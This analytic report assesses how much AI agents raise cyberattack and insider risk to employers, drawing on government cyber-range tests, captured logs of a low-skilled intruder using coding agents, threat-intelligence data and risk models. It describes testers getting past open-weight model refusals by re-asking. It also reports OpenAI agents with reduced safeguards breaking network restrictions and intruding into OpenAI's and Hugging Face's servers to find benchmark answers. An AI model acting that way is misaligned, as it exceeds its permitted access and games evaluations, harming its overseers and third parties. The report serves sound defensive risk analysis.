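The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its practice networks. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest that the true success rate under these conditions is at least about 78 per cent. An engineer who started GPT-6.2 Astra at six in the evening would typically find the network taken over by half past nine the next morning.

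The consultancy Booz Allen tested how far models could get with a stolen employee credential, a starting position more like an insider's. Mythos took administrator control on every attempt and found its own route to higher privileges, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. It scored 80 overall, compared with 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for Claude Opus 4.8. No novice in Meta's 2024 experiment managed to escalate their privileges.

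Agents improved much less at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 per cent on challenges in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion challenges it averaged 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy may not contradict this, because that network follows many recommended defensive practices but perhaps not all.

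### Safeguards and downloadable models

UK AISI switched off the safeguards of the models it tested on Zero Energy, so a member of the public would not get the same results. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, a user would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

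An engineer can avoid these safeguards by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The provider can't monitor such a model or withdraw it, and users can often undo its training to refuse requests. Refusals by open-weight models did little to hinder the testers in UK AISI's July comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

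Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its research on the subject, gives an average delay of four months for general capability since January 2026, so open-weight models seem to lag slightly more in hacking.

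In July, UK AISI itself estimated the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gave a range because the delay depends on the length of the task. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. On the institute's 32-step practice network, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as the older Opus 4.5. Either it lacked the skill for the next step or it could not sustain such a long operation.

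Opus 4.6 is one of the models that solved RAND's challenges. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to it on cybersecurity. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, nine days before RAND published the retest in which a commercial agent solved all the challenges. Employers' engineers could therefore probably download a model of roughly the same ability before their employers could read about that result. GLM-5.2 had weaker results on long attacks, so it is uncertain whether it would have solved the same challenges.

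Downloadable models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at its practice network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an engineer could make 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

By October, open-weight models could also attack widely used software. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these fixes into exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw was. But until the update arrives, an employee's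 browser is as exposed as anyone else's.

If the delay stays at six to seven months, a downloadable model will match GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. This is a rough projection, and UK AISI warned in July that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview.

### How much the user still matters

When an agent rarely succeeds by itself, the result depends largely on how well the person can notice its mistakes and suggest something better. As the agent improves, the person has less to add. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level, by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A novice and an expert who give such a model the same goal should get much the same attack. UK AISI considers that its Zero Energy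 results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

A simple model shows how far the argument goes. A user can rescue some of the agent's failures, and can also spoil some of its successes, for example by stopping it too early or choosing the wrong one of several answers:

success with agent = AI-alone rate × (1 − share of successes spoiled) + (1 − AI-alone rate) × share of failures rescued

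Suppose that an engineer without security training can't help an AI agent with any of the tasks it would fail alone, and causes it to fail one in ten of the tasks it would have solved. An expert causes no failures and helps the agent solve 40 per cent of the tasks it would have failed. The 40 per cent matches the William & Mary competition, where an agent's developers helped it solve two of the five challenges it had failed, but the other numbers are invented.

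| AI alone | Engineer with agent | Expert with agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 52% | 34 points |
| 50% | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| 90% | 81% | 94% | 13 points |

The gap between the expert and the engineer shrinks as the agent improves, but it does not disappear. When the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time, nearly all of the gap comes from the expert's ability to rescue the agent's failures. When it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, 9 of the 13 percentage points come from the engineer spoiling attempts the agent got right, so recognising when the agent is right matters more than hacking skill.

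How often an engineer would spoil a success depends on how easily they can check the agent's results. Some checks take no expertise. A flag is either correct or not, and running an exploit shows whether it works. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for flaws in how programs handle memory, partly because standard tools can confirm them automatically. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. But an engineer may be unable to tell whether the agent's plan will trigger an alarm, or whether its explanation of an unfamiliar program is right, until they act on it.

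Agents may also need help to recover from failure. The International AI Safety Report 2026 described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without a person, according to TechInformed. It concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks alone. The Zero Energy results largely supersede that conclusion, since both Astra models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. In RAND's retest, a person still had to handle hung processes, but this required general technical experience rather than security knowledge.

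The tools used with a model can matter as much as the model itself. In Booz Allen's test, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models on its own, but adding a cheap piece of software changed its performance enough to make that ranking unreliable. Experts are more likely to know that such software exists, but once someone shares it, an engineer can install it without understanding how it works.

Choosing a target is harder to delegate, and tests of agents usually skip this step by specifying the system to attack. An outsider may need considerable skill to work out where a company keeps its valuable data and which accounts give access to it, but an engineer who works there needs less.

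A trial could measure how much advantage security experts still have over engineers by giving both groups the same agent. It would need about 100 people in each group to detect a 13-point gap reliably. Some of the tasks would have to be too hard for the agent to solve alone, so that the experts' skills could make a difference.

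## A low-skilled intruder's recorded AI sessions

In the first half of 2026, a man with little apparent hacking skill used AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. He ran the agents from someone else's server. The owner noticed, copied his working directory and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June, draws on more than 1,000 recovered sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Experienced researchers started the agents in RAND's retest, whereas here an amateur used them against real targets.

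The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in mid-December, while RAND's volunteers were still failing the harder attack chains with chatbots. Agents from that period were already good enough for this man to breach companies, although he could look for easy targets.

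### What he supplied and what the agent supplied

Claude did nearly all the hacking. Codex helped research, review reports and examine machines, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. The table shows the usual division of labour, based on OALABS's report and accounts of it by HEAL Security and Help Net Security (*Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, 2026).

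| Stage | The man | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gave a vague order, such as "recon this" | Researched the services exposed to the internet |
| Finding a weakness | Very little | Identified possible vulnerabilities |
| Exploitation | Very little | Wrote the exploit code, ran it and checked that it had gained access |
| Taking data | Very little | Collected passwords, financial records and whole databases |
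| Assessing the data | Asked what it might be worth | Wrote a report on each victim and ranked the companies by estimated value |
| Making money | Would have had to do it himself | Suggested strategies |

He also supplied the intent, the servers and the AI accounts he had stolen. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. On 2 February, someone broke into the developer's server, and two weeks later the whole installation was on a machine the intruder controlled. His directory also contained archives of other stolen Claude installations, so this was probably how he usually got them.

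The intruder could move software between servers and keep it running, so he was not a complete beginner. OALABS judged his skill from his prompts, but vague prompts are weak evidence of ignorance. The professional developers of the best agent at the William & Mary competition also told it only to "solve the challenge". A misspelt prompt quoted in *Mythos Buster*, flyingpenguin's sceptical blog post about the case, is more revealing. In it, he asked Claude whether an attacker had a chance of getting a shell, meaning the ability to run commands on the target. He knew what he wanted but could not tell whether it was possible. An ordinary software engineer would probably have known at least as much as he did.

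Policy blocks were rare. The sessions contain ten, most of them in response to the intruder's plans to make money from the data.

The 14 breaches amount to about one per 70 sessions, but this is a poor measure of his success rate. The recovered directory also held the developer's older sessions, and it is unclear whether OALABS excluded them from its total. A session can also range from a single question to days of work.

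### Fourteen breaches and no known profit

He seems to have been much worse at the parts of the crime he had to do himself. He tried to steal a Bitcoin wallet, but it was encrypted and he could not open it. Strong encryption with a good password stops experts as well as novices, so a more capable model might not have helped him.

OALABS also found no evidence that he had sold any data or stolen any money. Claude had suggested options including extortion and selling access to other criminals, and had estimated how many dollars each victim's data might bring in. Those estimates are guesses, and acting on the suggestions would have required buyers, negotiation and a safe way to get paid. He could still have arranged a sale through a messaging service without mentioning it to the agent. The companies suffered a breach whether or not he profited.

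His worst failure was leaving evidence of his identity in the logs on another person's server. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent. OALABS concluded that he was a young man living in Addis Ababa, and flyingpenguin adds that his hours of activity matched the working day there.

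An AI agent can supply the technical knowledge a task requires, but someone who doesn't realise that editing a résumé on a hacked server is dangerous has no reason to ask about it. Practice exercises don't test this judgement because they end when the participant submits the flag.

### Other intruders' logs

One man's sessions do not show how much his lack of skill held him back. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, compared a range of attackers in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, using prompt histories and other files that attackers had exposed by mistake. Talos calls the collection "significant" but gives no total, and discusses about a dozen cases. The collection covers more people than OALABS's, though not necessarily more sessions. Only three of the cases have session counts, which are 5, 64 and 2.

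| Operator, as Talos assessed them | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little understanding of programming | A tool for flooding websites with traffic | A basic version worked, but the model resisted further changes |
| Novice looking for bug bounties | Finding flaws to report for money | Reports that were probably of low value |
| Junior to intermediate security tester | Testing shops, healthcare sites and other web services | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, none successful |
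| Experienced bulk mailer, weak programmer | A system for testing millions of email addresses | It ran, but with persistent faults, many of which the AI had introduced |
| Intermediate intruder, weaker programmer | Automated theft of passwords and source code | Data from 54 systems |
| Operators of an advanced attack toolkit | Unattended attacks from reconnaissance onwards | Several successful intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia |

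Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices could produce working malicious tools but struggled to improve them, while skilled attackers built systems that surprised the researchers. OALABS, in contrast, was struck by how little its intruder needed to know.

The two findings are compatible if a novice with an agent can breach poorly protected companies while an expert with the same agent can do much more. Most employers care whether the novice can do enough damage, and the 14 companies suggest that he sometimes can. The fifth row of the table also shows that a summary can easily make an attacker look less skilled than he is. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes this operator as a novice-to-intermediate software developer. Talos agrees about his programming but also rates him an intermediate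 systems and threat operator, so he already knew how to run an intrusion.

Talos had no independent test of anyone's ability and inferred skill from the same files that contained the results, which weakens its conclusion. If an analyst considers someone a novice partly because their project failed, skill and success will be correlated even if skill made no difference.

A third set of records suggests a weaker link. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components.

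The weak correlation does not mean that skill hardly affects success, because the score includes potential harm and the type of interface an attacker used. An account could have scored as dangerous without achieving anything. Claude also graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in its grades would tend to weaken the correlation. Still, the study suggests that providers can't identify the most dangerous users by looking for experts.

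What these attackers used AI for matters more to an employer worried about insiders. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network), while about 69 per cent used it to develop malware or other capabilities. An employee starts inside the network, so the records contain the least evidence about the part of an attack that an insider would need most. This may be changing, because Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using models in live operations in the second half of the period. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score also rose from about 33 to 56 per cent, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

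### No comparison and no count of attempts

None of these records has a control group. To calculate the uplift for OALABS's intruder, we would need to know how many companies he would have breached without AI. The number may be zero, since Claude wrote the exploits and he showed little sign of being able to write them himself. But unskilled people broke into companies before language models existed, using tools and instructions that others had shared.

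One of Talos's cases shows that a profitable attack can require little skill. A Turkish-speaking operator got into hundreds of file-sharing programs that still had default or weak passwords, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. At the peak, he was using 582 machines. Payment records confirm that he earned money, and they are the clearest evidence of income in any of Talos's cases. He used AI to manage his servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect it directly to the mining software, so AI may have contributed little to his income.

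In *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes campaigns against multiple victims that it says would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Investigators who have followed attackers for years can make an informed judgement about this, but nobody observed what would have happened without AI.

The case also does not show how often such people succeed. OALABS would have received the same files whether he was the only one to breach 14 companies among ten similar people who tried or among 100,000, but employers should be much more alarmed if it was ten. His case is still good evidence against the claim that only experts can breach real companies with AI, because a single counterexample would refute it.

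### Victims selected for their weaknesses

An intruder who will accept any victim needs only a very small chance of success against each one. In Talos's password-theft case, the attack program had a list of 9,180 systems, and the operator's files contained data from 54 of them, or about 0.6 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of success, trying about 500 systems would give him a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one. The rate for a typical system may be even lower, since his notes mention an original list of 90 million web addresses and he had a separate program for narrowing such lists.

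The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a larger operation against the same flaw, React2Shell, which affects software that many websites use. The operator, who used Claude Code to help run the attacks, scanned millions of targets and exploited more than 900. That is fewer than one in 2,000, if "millions" means at least two million.

An insider who wants their employer's data cannot move on to another company. The 14 breaches are therefore weak evidence of the chance of defeating one particular employer's defences, especially if that employer fixes known flaws promptly. But an insider already has an account and doesn't need to break in from the internet, which is what most of these intruders spent their effort on.

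### Who leaves logs behind

Captured logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them where others could find them. More careful attackers, who are probably more skilled on average, are missing, so the logs may make attackers who use AI look clumsier than they are. But published cases also make AI look more effective than it is, because researchers have more reason to publish a case with 14 victims than one in which somebody spent months achieving nothing. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

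Anthropic's sample doesn't have the first problem, since it includes people who never exposed a file. But it contains only accounts that the company detected, and from those Guru and colleagues selected the ones with enough detail to classify. It also leaves out anyone who used another company's model or a downloaded one.

OALABS recovered its logs from the server where the agent was running. An agent connected to a downloadable model can leave similar files if its user is equally careless about where he runs it. Flyingpenguin's claim that an attacker with a local model "leaves nothing" is therefore true of the provider's records, but not necessarily of the machine running the agent.

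Published cases as a whole have the same limitation. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks since 2023 in which someone used AI or is credibly suspected of using it. It dates 177 of them to 2026, up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. The share in which AI itself carried out part of the attack rose from 16 to 45 per cent. Its compilers warn that these figures count only the attacks people noticed and wrote up, and that this number may have grown faster than the number of attacks. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases. OALABS's case attracted plenty of coverage, but the articles mostly repeat one group's analysis of one set of files.

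### Real targets and no time limit

Despite these weaknesses, the logs show that at least one unskilled person with plenty of time could make some progress at hacking with AI, which the trials left open. The volunteers at Meta and RAND had only hours, whereas the intruder had the stolen installation for up to four months and could return to a target or abandon it whenever he liked.

His incentives also differed from a volunteer's, since he hoped to make money and risked prosecution. A study of volunteers can't show whether the motivation that AI seemed to give RAND's novices would keep someone going during a real crime. The intruder persisted through the break-ins but apparently failed to profit from them.

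Real companies may also have staff or software watching for intruders, unlike the practice machines in the trials. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests on passive systems are approaching saturation, where models solve nearly everything, and that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Captured logs are some evidence in the meantime, but they record only the attacker's side. Investigators could compare them with the 14 companies' own security records to find out which companies noticed him, how long they took and what alerted them.

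## From test tasks to a company's internal controls

Breaking into a practice machine takes hacking skill and little else. When an employee wants data that their employer keeps from them, hacking skill helps much more with some of the obstacles than with others.

Technical barriers are the software and hardware that keep people and systems apart. For example, a firewall separates the office network from the research servers, and encryption makes a stolen file unreadable. These barriers hold only until somebody finds a flaw or a configuration mistake, and hacking tests measure the ability to find them.

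Rules about access rights and approval prevent engineers from doing certain things on their own. An engineer may have no account on a system, or may need a colleague to approve a change before it takes effect. Software usually enforces these rules, so a flaw in that software can let the engineer bypass them. If there is no such flaw, the engineer needs another person to agree, and skill at finding flaws doesn't help.

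Monitoring consists of logs, automatic alerts and the people who respond to them. It may not block anything, but it raises the chance that someone will stop the attempt or identify the culprit afterwards.

Real safeguards often combine all of these. A company might keep its most valuable data on a separate network, require a second person to approve any export, and send an alert about any unusually large export. The table shows which kinds of control people or agents faced in the main studies and cases so far.

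| Task | Technical barriers | Rights and approval | Monitoring and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2024 test | Two easy machines | Account privileges | None |
| Reverse engineering study | Flaws to explain, not exploit | File permissions in one program | None |
| RAND's trial and retest | Three attack chains | Account privileges | None |
| Hacking competitions | Many separate challenges | Little | None |
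| OALABS's intruder | Real companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zero Energy | A hardened network | Single sign-on, separate workstation for administrators | Automatic protection, nobody responding |

None of the tests required a second person's approval, so they don't show how well a two-person rule would work. They are most informative about technical barriers, which recent models have become good at breaking.

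In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards got past such barriers, according to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026). The agents used previously unknown flaws to bypass network restrictions. They then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a benchmark. The agents apparently started inside OpenAI's systems, as an insider's agent would.

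Heldt and colleagues also tested agents on five pieces of software whose flaws had no published solutions, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In three of the five, agents scored higher at attacking than at repairing. Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest average attack score, 0.60 out of 1, but GLM-5.3, which any employee could download, scored 0.59. In 92 of 524 checks where a defender's repair had stopped the original attack, another attack still worked. An employer that fixes a reported flaw may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks.

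### The engineer and the volunteer

Participants in a hacking study start with an unfamiliar machine and have to work out what it does. An engineer at the company already has valid credentials, knows which systems matter and can often read the source code. They may also know which parts of the company's software are old or neglected.

UK AISI's staff were in a similar position when they used AI to search for configuration mistakes in a staging version of their research platform, a copy used to test changes. They found and fixed several real problems in two weeks. However, they had permission and the team included security specialists, so the exercise does not show what an ordinary engineer would have found alone.

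The British government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes similar work on government code. Many models performed about equally well with a good set-up, but the best findings still depended heavily on human experts to divide up the problem and recognise the wider context. Engineers may lack some of that expertise, but they know much of the context. The agents also flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them, which would be a bigger problem for an insider who had to check them on a live system.

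The engineer's disadvantages matter mainly because of monitoring. The employer's logs connect the engineer's actions to an account in their name from the start, whereas the intruder in OALABS's logs revealed his name through carelessness.

A volunteer who makes a mistake loses a few minutes, but an engineer caught in one failed attempt at work could lose their account, their job and any further chance to try.

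### How far models get in simulated networks

UK AISI's simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, resemble an employer's systems more closely than a single practice machine does. The 32-step network, The Last Ones, would take a human professional about 20 hours to complete, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

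UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The models began with access to the network, so they skipped much the same part of the attack that an insider could skip. But neither network had active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alert. UK AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

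Zero Energy, the network that both Astra models solved in every completed run, has much stronger barriers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate systems of Windows accounts, for the corporate, management and research parts of a fictional company. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic and has a dedicated workstation for administrators. UK AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

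They began on a machine connected to the network but had no username or password for the company's systems. A configuration error let them reach protected internal services without first taking over one of the outer machines. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), UK AISI considers this equivalent to starting with an existing foothold. An engineer would already have a foothold and would also have a valid account.

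Some of the conditions made the network easier to attack. UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on simulated machines. The systems also lacked the latest security updates. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through.

The test's most important gap for an employer is in monitoring. Each machine had software to block or report suspicious activity, but no security team read the alerts and no person or AI responded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours. That could give a company time to react if somebody was watching, though the test does not show whether anyone would have noticed.

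UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It plans separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold inside it. The second kind would be more relevant to insiders, especially if the model also had an ordinary employee's account.

### When the tests become too easy

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues warned that CTFs might be approaching saturation and that networks of passive, vulnerable machines might soon follow.

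UK AISI's short tasks show how quickly this can happen. In late 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models' average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50 per cent. By May 2026, UK AISI had to limit how much text the models could process, because they otherwise succeeded too often for it to estimate how long a task they could handle.

In a post that Constantin quotes, UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The network can still distinguish the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, but it can measure a future model's improvement over GPT-6.2 Astra only by speed and cost.

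A test that a model has almost fully solved is little guide to how the model would do against harder targets. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in Irregular's simplest set at least once. On a set that uses real software and hardware without planted flaws, it succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, and solved none at the highest level. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on only 14 to 17 per cent at the first three levels. Well-built technical barriers could therefore still stop the model, but the rapid improvement suggests that employers shouldn't rely on this for long.

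Poor results can be misleading too, because a model may do much better with a different tool. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested attack tools on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines with known flaws. The best existing tool, running on Claude Sonnet 4, reached valuable data or machines in 3 of the networks. The researchers' own tool did so in 37 with the same model. It let the model plan the attack in general terms and left the detailed commands to specialised programs.

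A model tested with a weak tool can look harmless, then become much more dangerous when someone publishes a better tool. In Singer and colleagues' tests, successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop such an attack.

### Experiments with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking AI agent running on Opus 4.6 an hour to capture flags on two simulated networks, first without opposition and then against defending AI agents.

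| Network | No defender | One machine defended | All machines defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine hardly helped on the larger network, because the attacker could use another machine with the same flaw. Defending all of them stopped the attacker completely. A single agent with administrator access to every machine did this for $1 to $7.

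These results mostly show the effect of stronger barriers, so they are weaker evidence for monitoring than they appear. The defending agents took 3 to 15 minutes to tighten security, while the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag, even unopposed. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would halt work at a real company.

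Two exercises on more realistic networks, intended for professional training, gave mixed results. On a military intelligence network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a company network, the defender cut the attacker's speed by two-thirds and the number of machines it took over by 45 per cent. The defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network.

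Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a smaller model as the defender on the company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model, but it left the passwords unchanged and locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. An employer needs to test both whether an alert goes off and how well its staff respond to it.

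The researchers work partly for companies that sell such tools, and they report only one result for most combinations of network and defence. Their attacker also started without an account inside the company. A company can treat any activity from a stranger's machine as suspicious, but it has to let employees do their jobs. The same defences might therefore be less effective against an insider, unless the company knows what each employee normally does.

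*Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments that measure detection more directly. An AI model imitates five known attacker groups while an AI defender reviews alerts, logins and network traffic. The researchers record how long the defender takes to notice the attacker after its first observable action, and what alerted the defender. Employers need such measurements for attackers who start from an ordinary employee's account.

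### How detection changes the odds

Suppose that an engineer must complete five steps to reach some restricted data, with a 50 per cent chance at each step without AI and 90 per cent with it. Suppose also that the employer has a 20 per cent chance of detecting each step, and that detection ends the attempt. All of these numbers are invented. The engineer's chances of completing the whole chain, with one try at each step, are:

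without AI or detection = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

with AI but no detection = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

with AI and detection = (0.9 × 0.8)⁵ ≈ 19 per cent

Detection reduces the AI-assisted engineer's chance by two thirds, to 19 per cent, which is still about six times the unaided engineer's chance on an unmonitored network. The employer would have to detect about 44 per cent of steps to bring the AI-assisted engineer's chance back down to 3 per cent.

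The example assumes that the steps are independent, that each is equally likely to trigger detection, and that AI changes only the chance of success. But AI could make detection more likely if an agent tries many things quickly, or less likely if it makes fewer mistakes. Some steps may attract no attention because they are part of an engineer's normal work, while others may be almost certain to raise an alarm. Irregular's results on evasion suggest that agents are still worse at avoiding detection than at breaking in.

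The assumption of one try per step matters a great deal. If the engineer can repeat a failed step until they succeed or get caught, and each try carries the same 20 per cent risk, the chances are:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step, no detection | 3% | 59% |
| One try per step, with detection | 1% | 19% |
| Repeated tries, with detection | 13% | 29% |
| Repeated tries, no detection | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

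On an unmonitored network, a patient engineer eventually succeeds with or without AI, provided that no step is impossible for them, so AI only saves time. With monitoring, each failed try risks detection, so AI also lowers the engineer's risk of getting caught by reducing the number of failures. But repeated tries help an unaided engineer more than one with AI, so AI only about doubles the chance of success, compared with a nineteenfold increase when the engineer gets one try per step.

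If the employer notices a step but responds only after the engineer has finished, the chance of completing the chain with one try per step stays at 59 per cent. The employer would detect at least one step in about two thirds of the completed attacks. It would lose the data but could identify the engineer, who acted from inside the company under a known account. The risk of being identified may deter many employees from trying, an effect that no hacking test measures.

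### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of risk

Since nobody has run a trial of insiders against real controls, an employer might ask experts to estimate the missing numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their models calculates risk from four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

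To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. They first used past cases and intelligence about attackers to estimate the risk with little or no AI. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that performed at a given level on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and gave a range for each estimate. A computer drew values from these ranges many times and combined them to produce a distribution of possible damage.

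In the models, the AI of the time increased the total risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack, but it did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones. AI helped most with three of the catalogue's 14 categories of activity: getting in, running malicious code and causing damage. An insider already has a way in, so some of that help would be of little use to them.

RAND's trial found mostly insignificant effects with chatbots from roughly the same period. The two results are compatible because the risk models also include additional attackers and more frequent attempts, while the trial measured only whether a given person succeeded. But the trial tested the researchers' expectations against how participants performed, and an expert's estimate has no such check. Nine experts can also share a mistaken belief, and their agreement then makes the estimate look more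 reliable than it is.

Small errors also compound over the steps of an attack. If experts think an attacker's chance at each of five steps is between 70 and 90 per cent, the chance of completing all five is between 17 and 59 per cent. Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and that their estimates of AI's effect varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The least certain estimates now matter most, because models can do most of those harder tasks.

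Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The models' estimates closely matched the human experts' for probabilities but were often lower for quantities. The match on probabilities may only mean that the models had learned the same opinions from their training data.

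The benchmarks have also become less useful. The best models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so a risk model based on that score would give almost the same estimate for these models and any more capable successor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will help experts pinpoint where they disagree, which is a more realistic use.

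An employer could apply the same structure to its own staff and replace some of the guesses with measurements. For example, it could authorise an engineer using an agent to attempt a harmless but normally forbidden action, without warning the security team, and record whether anyone noticed in time. This would test approval rules and monitoring as well as the technical barriers. A precise estimate would require many exercises. If the team noticed 8 attempts out of 10, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.
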